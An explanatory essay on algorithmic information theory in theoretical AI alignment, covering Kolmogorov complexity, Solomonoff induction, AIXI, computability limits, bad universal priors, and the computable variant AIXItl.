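# Algorithmic information theory in theoretical AI alignment: Solomonoff induction, AIXI and three research agendas

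## Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures how much information an object contains by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded it independently in the 1960s. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a measure of information, and Chaitin a definition of randomness.

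Two idealised reasoners grew out of this work. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence by weighing every program that could have produced the sequence so far. AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards to that predictor. No computer can run either, but researchers in theoretical AI alignment, who study mathematically how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, use them as definitions of perfect prediction and perfect planning. Several lines of alignment theory now refer to these ideals, but easily overlooked details of the definitions determine whether results from one line apply to another.

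### Program length as a measure of information

A universal machine is a computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has a description of that computer. A laptop would be one if its memory were unlimited. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules.

Choose one universal machine, call it U, and write its programs as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

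K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the number of bits in the program p.

Two strings of a million bits each can differ greatly in complexity. Suppose the first alternates 0 and 1, and the second records a million flips of a fair coin. An instruction such as "print 01 half a million times" produces the first string, so that string's complexity is at most a few hundred bits. The second string almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that quotes it in full, so its complexity is about a million bits. Probability theory does not distinguish the two, because a fair coin produces either string with the same probability, 2^(−1,000,000). Bédard uses a similar pair to motivate a measure that applies to individual objects.

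The "almost certainly" follows from a counting argument. There are 2^n strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^c of these strings has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

The rest of the theory depends on programs being self-delimiting, which means the machine can tell from the bits alone where a program ends. No program can then be the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, and the sum of 2^(−length) over them is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Kraft's inequality, a basic theorem of coding, guarantees that this sum never exceeds 1 for any such set, which allows 2^(−length) to act as a probability.

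Solomonoff's first version did not require programs to be self-delimiting, and its sums were infinite. As Bédard shows, some machine prints x whatever its input is, so any string placed after that machine's description counts as a program for x. The strings of each length then add the same amount to the total. Self-delimiting programs avoid this but are slightly longer, because a program that quotes an n-bit string must also specify n. The complexity of an n-bit string is therefore at most n + K(n) plus a constant. For a million-bit string, the extra length is some tens of bits.

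### What changes with the machine

K(x) depends on the choice of U, and a different machine gives different numbers. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a fixed number b such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ b

The constant b comes from the code that one machine needs to run the other's programs. Let q be the shortest program for x on V. U can run V's programs once it has a description of V, so that description followed by q makes U print x. The description has the same length whatever x is, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus that length. The same argument works with the machines swapped. For Python and LISP, the constant is the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reports that Solomonoff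 called this code "translation instructions".

Bauwens and his co-authors quote Kolmogorov's guess that the constant between reasonable machines should be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. But a constant of a few hundred bits is larger than a fifty-bit string, so the complexity of a string that short depends heavily on the choice of machine.

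Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order in which we choose the machines and the string also matters. If we fix two machines and then let the string grow, the difference between its two complexities per bit approaches zero. But if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. For example, a universal machine that prints *War and Peace* when its program is the single bit 0 would satisfy every definition given so far.

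Many theorems hold despite a shift of this kind. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their separate complexities, up to a logarithmic term. Other statements depend on the choice of machine. Bauwens and his co-authors note that for plain complexity, which lacks the self-delimiting condition, some universal machines give only even values and others only odd ones. Two theories that rest on different machines can exchange only results that hold despite the shift.

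### The universal prior

Solomonoff's next step was to turn program length into probability. His construction uses a monotone machine, which reads its program from left to right, writes output bits as it goes, and never erases one. Feed such a machine, universal like U, with coin flips instead of a program. The universal prior gives a string x the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

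The sum counts each program once, cut off at the bit where it has finished outputting x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1, given the data x, is M(x1)/M(x).

After a million alternating bits, the short program that alternates forever has most of the weight. A program that alternates up to this point and then prints only zeros must also specify when to switch, which usually makes it longer, and each additional bit halves its weight. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present the scheme as a way to reconcile the maxim of keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, which they trace to Epicurus, with Occam's razor, which prefers the simpler hypothesis. The online tutorial *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that if every history of the world were equally likely, the past would be no guide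 to the future. The universal prior spreads probability evenly over programs instead of histories, which makes regular histories more likely.

M falls short of an ordinary probability distribution in one respect. A program may print x and then run for ever without printing anything more. Its weight counts towards M(x), but towards neither M(x0) nor M(x1). So the two continuations can add up to less than the whole:

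M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1)

A function with this property, and with a value of at most 1 for the empty string, is a semimeasure. Some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends at that point. Sterkenburg is unconvinced and treats semimeasures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a hypothesis class with the right closure properties.

The class needs lower semicomputability. A function is lower semicomputable if some program can produce an endless series of estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value. M is lower semicomputable because an algorithm can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−program length) to a running total whenever a program prints something that begins with x. The total approaches M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) it still is, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print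 x.

Solomonoff induction uses lower semicomputable semimeasures as its hypotheses instead of computable probability distributions, because no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else, and a mixture of them all is not itself computable. A program can easily list the monotone machines, and each machine, fed with coin flips, produces one lower semicomputable semimeasure. The resulting class contains a mixture of all its own members.

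This gives the second definition of the universal prior. List all the lower semicomputable semimeasures as ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Give each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and take the average:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x)

The definitions by programs and by mixtures agree because a universal machine reads the first bits of a program as a description of another monotone machine and the remaining bits as that machine's input. When the bits are coin flips, the probability that they spell out the description is the weight of the corresponding hypothesis. The remaining flips then produce outputs with the probabilities that the hypothesis assigns. A sum over programs is therefore a weighted sum over hypotheses.

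Authors differ over the weights. The usual choice is 2^(−K(i)), which gives more weight to hypotheses that are early in the list or have a simple index. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also allow wᵢ = 1/(i(i+1)), which is defined without reference to programs. The resulting priors agree on every string up to a constant factor. A constant factor in probability is an additive constant in bits, so this is the invariance theorem again, with the same weakness when the data are short.

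### Dominance and the loss bound

Everything good about the universal prior as a predictor follows from one inequality. The terms in the mixture are never negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x), for every string x

The mixture dominates each hypothesis in the class, meaning that the probability it assigns is always at least the hypothesis's probability multiplied by the hypothesis's fixed, positive weight.

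To see what dominance is worth, score a predictor by log loss. If it gave probability p to the bit that actually came, it loses −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit, and a confident wrong prediction costs a great deal. Over a whole sequence the probabilities multiply, so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the entire sequence. The extra loss of the mixture compared with hypothesis i is then

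−log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ νᵢ(x) ≤ −log₂ wᵢ

Suppose a hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down and so has weight 2^(−100). The mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's total loss by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. A predictor would lose the same amount by guessing fifty-fifty on 100 bits that the hypothesis correctly predicted with certainty. Over a billion observations, the excess averages at most 10^(−7) bits per observation.

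This result holds on every sequence and for every hypothesis in the class at once, including whichever performs best in hindsight, without assuming that the hypothesis is true. If the data do come from one of the hypotheses, and that hypothesis is a proper probability measure, then the mixture's predictions also converge to the correct ones with probability 1. Sterkenburg derives both results from dominance.

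He also points out that dominance requires only positive weights. A mixture that gave its largest weights to strange and complicated hypotheses would still satisfy the inequality, with different constants. He concludes that the theorem explains why it helps to include every hypothesis, but that it is much less clear that it explains why we should favour simple ones, as Occam's razor recommends. This objection seems right about the asymptotic guarantee. Simplicity still affects the size of the constants, but that size depends on the choice of machine.

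A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose there are only three hypotheses, each with a self-delimiting code: "all zeros" has code 0 and weight 1/2, "alternating, starting with 0" has code 10 and weight 1/4, and "fair coin" has code 11 and weight 1/4. The data arrive as 0, 1, 0, 1. Each entry under a hypothesis is the hypothesis's initial weight times the probability it assigns to the data so far.

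| Data so far | All zeros | Alternating | Fair coin | Mixture | Probability given to the latest bit | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | – | – |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 5/14 | 1.49 |
| 010 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 9/32 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| 0101 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 17/64 | 17/18 | 0.08 |

The alternating hypothesis predicted every bit with certainty and had zero loss. The mixture lost 1.91 bits in total. The bound for a hypothesis of weight 1/4 is 2 bits, so if the alternation continues forever, the mixture will lose less than 0.09 bits on all future predictions combined. The alternating hypothesis now has 16/17 of the weight, and the mixture assigns a probability of 33/34 to the next bit being 0.

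The second observation accounted for 1.49 of the 1.91 bits of loss because it refuted "all zeros", which until then had been the leading hypothesis. The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. A hypothesis with large weight may agree with the true one for a million observations and differ on the next. The mixture can then lose all 100 bits allowed by the bound on that one observation, having given it a probability of about 2^(−100). This is harmless if only the predictor's average score matters, but less so if something important depends on that one prediction.

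The example also shows how a semimeasure loses mass. If we replace "all zeros" with a program that prints a single 0 and then nothing more, the string 0 still has probability 7/8, but its continuations 00 and 01 have probabilities 1/16 and 5/16, which add up to 3/8. The missing 1/2 is the weight of the program that stopped printing. The loss bound for the alternating hypothesis is still 2 bits.

### AIXI

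A predictor only watches. AIXI acts as well, in cycles numbered from 1 to some final cycle m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment answers with an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. In a game of chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 on every move before that. In Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the whole agent fits on one line:

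aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the universal prior, adapted to an environment that responds to actions. Each q is a program for a possible environment, which prints observations and rewards given the agent's actions. The sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then continue with the particular future under consideration, and each contributes 2^(−length). AIXI learns by permanently dropping programs whose output disagrees with the history. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

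The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward the agent would collect from now until the end. The alternating "max" and "Σ" in front of it represent planning. Each "max" selects the best action available at a future cycle, and each "Σ" averages over the environment's possible responses, which the agent cannot control. Chess programs search a tree of moves in a similar way, but use the opponent's best reply instead of an average. The "arg max" at the front picks the action that begins the best plan. AIXI takes that action, observes the result, and repeats the calculation.

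Suppose one cycle remains and only two environment programs still fit the history. The first is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The second is 5 bits long and gives 0 for the left button and 3 for the right. The left button scores 1 × 1/8 = 4/32 and the right button 3 × 1/32 = 3/32, so AIXI presses left. If the second program gave 5 instead of 3, the right button would score 5/32 and AIXI would press right. An environment that is a quarter as probable as another under AIXI's prior can therefore still determine its action if the difference in reward is large enough.

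More recent papers define AIXI in two steps. They first form a mixture environment, which is a weighted average over a class of environments. Each environment in the class gives the probability of the agent's percepts (its observations and rewards) in response to its actions. They then define AIXI as the policy that is optimal in that mixture, as in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). Hutter's class consists of the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. "Chronological" means that a percept may depend on the actions up to that moment but not on later ones.

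AIXI is the best possible agent on average, though it does not get the highest reward in every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This is close to being true by definition, since AIXI maximises exactly that average. The result is still informative because the average covers so many environments, including changing ones, ones that contain other computable agents, and ones that pose any task a computable reward function can express.

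The guarantee for action is weaker than the one for prediction. A poor choice of universal machine adds only a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss, but it may permanently change how an agent behaves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites results by Jan Leike, Hutter and Laurent Orseau which show that AIXI need not converge to optimal behaviour if its universal prior is badly chosen. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent's observations depend on its actions. If an agent's prior makes it expect disaster behind a certain door, it does not open the door and so never gets the observation that would correct this expectation.

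Philosophers of mind would also call AIXI a dualist, or Cartesian, agent, because it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who has no reason to think that the game is computing the player.

### A reference point or a shared vocabulary

Three research agendas in alignment theory are closely related to these ideals: infra-Bayesian physicalism, logical induction and natural abstractions. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* develops a decision theory whose hypotheses are joint beliefs about what programs output and what state the physical world is in, so that an agent can ask which computations the universe is running. *Logical Induction* (2016), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, introduces a computable process that sets prices on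 logical sentences so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at bounded risk. The natural abstractions agenda looks for concepts that different minds can be expected to share. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which one agent's internal variables must be functions of another's.

All three agendas have some connection to Solomonoff induction or AIXI, which can serve as a standard of comparison, a tool inside an argument, or a target of criticism. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as a standard, treating it as an upper bound on machine intelligence, and Rathmanner and Hutter describe Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. The essay *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar*, which belongs to the natural abstractions agenda, uses Solomonoff induction as a tool to examine how a customer and a bartender who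 both reason this way manage to agree on which drinks count as the same kind. As an example of criticism, Genewein and colleagues list logical induction among the frameworks that AIXI's limitations helped to motivate.

For comparing the agendas, a reference point is an object that all of them define in the same way and to which their results can be related by proof. None of these uses makes the ideal a reference point in this sense. The practical test is to combine a theorem about the ideal from one agenda with a theorem about it from another. If the two together imply something about how the agendas' own constructions compare, without new assumptions, the ideal is a reference point. Otherwise, the agendas share only a vocabulary.

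The loss bound shows what passing would look like. Suppose one agenda proves that its predictor A loses at most 50 bits more than the universal prior on any sequence, and another agenda's predictor B is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with weight 2^(−100). By dominance, the universal prior loses at most 100 bits more than B. A therefore loses at most 150 bits more than B, even if A's designers had never heard of B. The invariance theorem allows a similar comparison between programming languages. If the complexities measured in two languages each differ from those measured with U by at most a known constant, they differ from each other by at most the sum of the two constants.

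No computable predictor can stay within a fixed number of bits of the universal prior on every sequence, for reasons that go back to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A computable construction therefore has to be related to the universal prior in some weaker way, and the question is whether loss bounds can still be chained through that relation. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that logical inductors "perform universal empirical induction given enough time to think". Carrying a loss bound from logical inductors to Solomonoff induction would also require knowing which class of hypotheses the induction is universal over and how its errors are scored.

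Even within Hutter's own framework, theorems about one model may not hold for another with a similar description. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that applies the universal prior to the joint sequence of actions and percepts, as if one process had generated both, and derives its percept predictions from that. The original AIXI treats the actions as given and predicts only the percepts. Both models deserve the name "universal", and both come from mixtures of lower semicomputable semimeasures, but their predictions differ even in a simple environment where each percept copies the action before it. There, the original gives the correct percepts at least a fixed positive probability whatever the actions are, while the variant's probability for them falls to zero for some sequence of actions. The variant therefore does not dominate the original, and a loss bound proved for the original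 does not carry over to it.

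## Why the ideal cannot be computed, and what approximations keep

To use the universal prior as a standard for computable methods, we need to know how far they must fall short of it. Hilary Putnam supplied much of the answer in 1963, while criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. He considered two conditions that a universal prediction method ought to meet. Its predictions should eventually become correct on every computable sequence, meaning one that some program prints, and a program should be able to calculate those predictions.

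### Putnam's diagonal argument

No method meets both conditions, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it, one bit at a time:

1. Run the predictor on the bits written so far and read off its probability that the next bit is 1.
2. If that probability is below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
3. Go back to the first step.

A program can carry out these steps because the predictor is computable, so the resulting sequence is computable too. But the predictor never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the bit that comes next, so its predictions never become correct, and its log loss is at least one bit on every observation.

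Laplace's rule of succession is a simple case. After n bits, the rule gives the next bit a probability of (number of ones + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. The first probability is 1/2, so we write 0. The next is 1/3, so we write 1. The next two are 1/2 and 2/5, so we write 0 and 1, and the sequence keeps alternating forever. The rule ignores the order of the bits, so its probabilities stay close to 1/2 however long the alternation lasts. A predictor that also detects alternation would do well on this sequence, but the same three steps would produce a different sequence that it predicts badly.

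The argument also implies that no computable predictor can stay within a fixed number of bits of the universal prior on every sequence. If the program that builds the hostile sequence is 500 bits long, the universal prior loses at most 500 bits on the whole sequence, while the computable predictor loses at least a million bits on the first million observations.

### The escape through semimeasures

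Ordinary functions raise the same difficulty. Suppose a single program could run every computable function that always returns an answer, and write f(i, x) for the answer of function number i to the input x. The function g(x) = f(x, x) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, but it would differ from every function i at the input i. So there is no such program. The contradiction disappears if we allow functions that run forever on some inputs, because f(i, i) may then have no value to add 1 to. Universal machines do exist for this larger class.

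Solomonoff proposed a similar move for probabilities, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. They allowed all lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose values a program can approach from below. This larger class includes the universal prior itself.

Approximating from below works for the probability of a whole string but fails for predictions. The predicted probability that 1 follows x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and although our estimates of both numbers can only rise, their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs run so far give 1/8 for M(x1) and 1/4 for M(x), so the estimated prediction is 50%. If a newly discovered program with weight 1/4 prints x0, the estimate of M(x) rises to 1/2 and the prediction falls to 25%. If another program of the same weight then prints x1, the prediction returns to 50%.

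*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contains the first proof that no algorithm can approach the universal prior's predictions from below. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof, also by diagonalization. Suppose a program could approach the predictions from below. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the program's estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds 1/2, then a 0, and repeating. The estimate must exceed 1/2 eventually each time, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable, and the universal prior's predictions become correct on every computable sequence. The resulting sequence is also computable, but it contains infinitely many 0s, each at a point where the universal prior assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1. So the predictions never become correct on this sequence, which is a contradiction.

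The predictions are only limit-computable. A function is limit-computable if some program produces a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, though an estimate may be worse than the one before it and we never learn when the series has settled. Anyone who uses such a method must therefore decide when to stop and act on the current estimate. A computer can only follow a stopping rule that a program can carry out, and such a rule makes the method as a whole computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

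Admitting all limit-computable predictors as possible methods does not help either. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. A computer with such an oracle can calculate every limit-computable function, so it can also carry out Putnam's three steps against any limit-computable predictor. The sequence that defeats the predictor is then limit-computable as well. The same happens at every higher level of computability.

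Sterkenburg concludes that the move to semimeasures gains little, because the universal prior still does not provide computable predictions. Once we give up on computability, a plain mixture of all computable probability distributions already learns every computable sequence, and it has no missing probability to explain. This conclusion seems right for the philosophical question of whether a universal method exists. Semimeasures are still useful mathematically because, of the two classes, only theirs contains its own mixture, and many proofs about AIXI rely on that.

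### The place of AIXI in the hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary computation. Level 1 contains the computable functions and level 2 the limit-computable ones. Level 3 requires an oracle that solves the halting problem for computers that already have a halting oracle, and level 4 requires one more step of the same kind. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent should be no higher than level 2, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything above it.

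AIXI as Hutter first defined it lies higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, partly because it must choose the best action. Establishing that two actions are exactly equally good is harder than finding the better of two unequal ones. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem.

The other reason is that, with an infinite future, the original definition counts only rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. The original definition prefers the second button, although the first gives a hundred times the reward. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so it prefers the first button. This change also lowers the level. The table gives the lowest level at which they place each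 version.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| Infinite future, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| Infinite future, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

The margin ε can shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent gives up little by accepting it.

No choice of universal machine makes AIXI itself computable. Suppose AIXI's policy were computable. There would then be a computable environment that gives zero reward as long as the agent follows this policy, and the maximum reward of 1 forever after the agent first departs from it. This environment has some positive weight w in AIXI's prior. As AIXI follows its policy and receives only zeros, the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below w. But the environment is still consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so its weight is still at least w, and departing is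 therefore worth at least w. AIXI would then depart from the policy that it follows by definition, which is a contradiction.

### What a bad universal machine can do

The invariance theorem limits how much a string's complexity can differ between two universal machines, but it constrains their predictions much less. Suppose that on machine A the program for "zeros forever" takes 10 bits and the program for "a thousand zeros, then ones forever" takes 30 bits, and that on machine B the lengths are swapped. After a thousand zeros, if we ignore all other programs, the prior based on A gives odds of about a million to one that the next bit is 0, while the prior based on B gives the same odds that it is 1.

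If a computable random process generates the data, the two priors' predictions converge to each other with probability 1. But Sterkenburg notes that for each pair of universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. Dominance keeps the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data within fixed bounds, but the ratio can keep rising and falling within those bounds forever, and it changes whenever the two priors assign different probabilities to the bit that comes next.

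A bad choice of universal Turing machine can do more lasting harm to an agent than to a predictor, because the agent may never observe what it got wrong. The main construction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy we choose, such as doing nothing.

Call the chosen policy π and start from any universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and that pays zero reward for ever after the agent first departs from it. The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

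ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The mixture ξ′ is still universal, because it gives positive weight to every environment that ξ does. The environments ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

With ε = 0.01, AIXI gives 99% probability to an environment that would punish any departure from π. If the highest possible value is 1, a departure is worth at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. If AIXI expects π to yield more than 0.01, it follows π. It then never tests the threat, so it never learns that the punishment would not happen.

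The dogmatic prior is almost as good a predictor as the original. It gives ξ a weight of 0.005, so by dominance its total log loss is at most 7.6 bits higher than ξ's, whatever the agent does and observes. A change in the prior that adds so little to a predictor's loss can therefore determine everything an agent does.

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. Given a row of slot machines, it can keep playing any machine that pays something forever. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem in the prediction task, because the threat of losing later rewards has no effect on it.

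Leike and Hutter's indifference prior applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Its universal machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Every key has the same weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of rewards. All policies are therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

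These constructions undermine several results that seemed to show that AIXI is superior. Legg–Hutter intelligence is the average value an agent achieves across environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest score if the test and the agent use the same prior. If the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and some priors give nearly the highest score to an agent that does nothing. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, because for any policy, some environment gives it high reward and gives competing policies low reward.

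One proposal for excluding unnatural machines is to require that the machine and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translation. We would still have to choose the reference machine, and some dogmatic priors would remain, because Leike and Hutter's bounds on the translations depend mainly on the complexity of π and ε, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a natural weighting of machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he needed does not exist.

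More exploration is a better remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that such an agent's value converges to the optimal value in an average sense. It also proves that, under mild conditions on how the agent discounts the future, its average shortfall in reward tends to zero in environments that allow recovery from mistakes. In other environments, exploration can lead the agent into a trap, where its behaviour may count as optimal only because nothing better remains possible. A guarantee that holds for every universal machine therefore requires the agent to sometimes take serious risks to learn.

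### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction thus have two objections to answer, one about the choice of machine and one about computability. There are standard replies to both, but the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that nobody can give both replies at once. Sterkenburg endorses the observation behind the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Each universal machine gives a different universal prior, and nothing in the theory selects one of them.
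2. The standard reply is that the choice ceases to matter. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so with probability 1 their predictions come together as the data grow.
3. No universal prior is computable, so no scientist or AI system can use one.
4. The standard reply is that we can use a computable approximation.
5. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may do so for different sequences, and then they do not dominate each other.
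6. The convergence in step 2 depended on dominance. It therefore need not hold for the approximations in step 4.

In the worst case, two predictors given the same data can end up as far apart as possible. One predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Another gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to the sequence of all zeros. If the data consist only of zeros, the second predictor soon assigns a probability close to 1 to every later bit being zero, while the first still assigns that future a probability of 0.

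Defenders might accept only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. The approximations would then converge, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. This is the kind of substantive assumption about the world that a universal prior was meant to avoid.

Another reply is that the approximations are only calculating tools and the reasoner's real probabilities are those of the universal prior. This would remove the contradiction, but a physical reasoner would then hold probabilities that it can neither calculate nor reliably act on, and it is hard to say what would make these its probabilities rather than some others. Someone who regards every prior as a personal starting point can readily accept the whole argument, but must give up the claim that one family of priors is objectively right.

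The dilemma seems sound against anyone who wants the universal prior to be both objective and usable. It is weaker against a theorist who uses the prior only in proofs, because they can choose and specify one machine without ever running anything.

### The ideal as a standard for machine learning

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg doubts that it offers machine learning much guidance. His argument relies on the point that the prior succeeds because of dominance. Even the definition does not require a preference for short programs, because we can feed the universal machine bits from many other computable random processes instead of fair coin flips. Program length then no longer determines the weights, but the resulting class of priors is the same and the dominance theorem still holds.

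Sterkenburg then separates a descriptive claim from a normative one. The descriptive claim is that machine learning, as it scales up, is approaching Solomonoff induction. He replies that every computable method approximates Solomonoff induction for some universal machine. Given any such method and a limit on running time, we can design a universal machine on which only that method runs within the limit. Because the description fits every computable method, we learn nothing from it about the methods researchers actually use.

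The normative claim is that researchers ought to approximate the ideal. But there are infinitely many universal priors, and the theory does not establish which approximations work better with limited data. Every approximation also loses the one property that distinguished the ideal, its ability to learn all computable sequences. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

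Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who sampled the parameters of neural networks at random and found that the networks favour functions with short descriptions under a standard compression method. He considers the finding interesting but sees no reason to connect it with Solomonoff induction. Every predictor favours what is simple under some way of describing data, and the useful question is which descriptions suit the data at hand.

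Two arguments support the ideal despite this criticism. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) set out to derive Solomonoff induction from four demands on an agent's external behaviour: rationality, computability, indifference and consistency over time. If the derivation succeeds, anyone who rejects the ideal must reject one of these demands. Solomonoff induction also has a strong error bound. If a predictor that knows the true random process makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a number of order √E. This explains why the choice of prior can be unimportant for prediction when the machine is fixed and the run of data is long.

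Defenders can add that an ideal need not be attainable to be useful. Philosophers study norms of perfect rationality that no human satisfies, and engineers compare real heat engines with Carnot's limit on efficiency, which none of them reaches. But two temperatures determine Carnot's limit uniquely, whereas the universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Even Leike and Hutter, who allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard, call it a relative theory that depends on the machine. Sterkenburg's criticism therefore counts much more against advice about which learning algorithm to build than against theorems that hold for every universal machine.

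### AIXItl

Researchers have also replaced the ideal with something a computer could in principle run. Hutter's substitute for AIXI is AIXItl, where t limits the computing time per cycle and l limits the length of a policy's program. It considers only programs that output both an action and an estimate of how much reward they will earn. Before it acts, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that one of these proofs shows never overestimate their own value. In each cycle it runs the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

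The proofs show that a program never overstates its expected reward. Without them, a program could gain control by outputting an enormous reward estimate. They also guarantee that AIXItl performs at least as well as any program within the limits t and l that has a sufficiently short proof, judged by expected reward under the universal prior.

According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, each cycle takes time of order 2^l × t, and the time for the initial search grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. With l = 100, which allows programs of only about twelve characters, and a microsecond for each program, a single action would take about 4 × 10^16 years. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the agent we would want instead, which would match every rival with computing time t while using no more than t itself. Such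 an agent may not exist, for the same reason that no computable distribution dominates all the others.

More resources do not necessarily bring AIXItl closer to AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a "Gödel prior" under which AIXItl takes no actions at all. The construction uses the fact that a formal system such as ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Under this prior, the system can prove something about the results of only finitely many computations, so AIXItl cannot verify the programs it needs, even with longer proofs in the same system.

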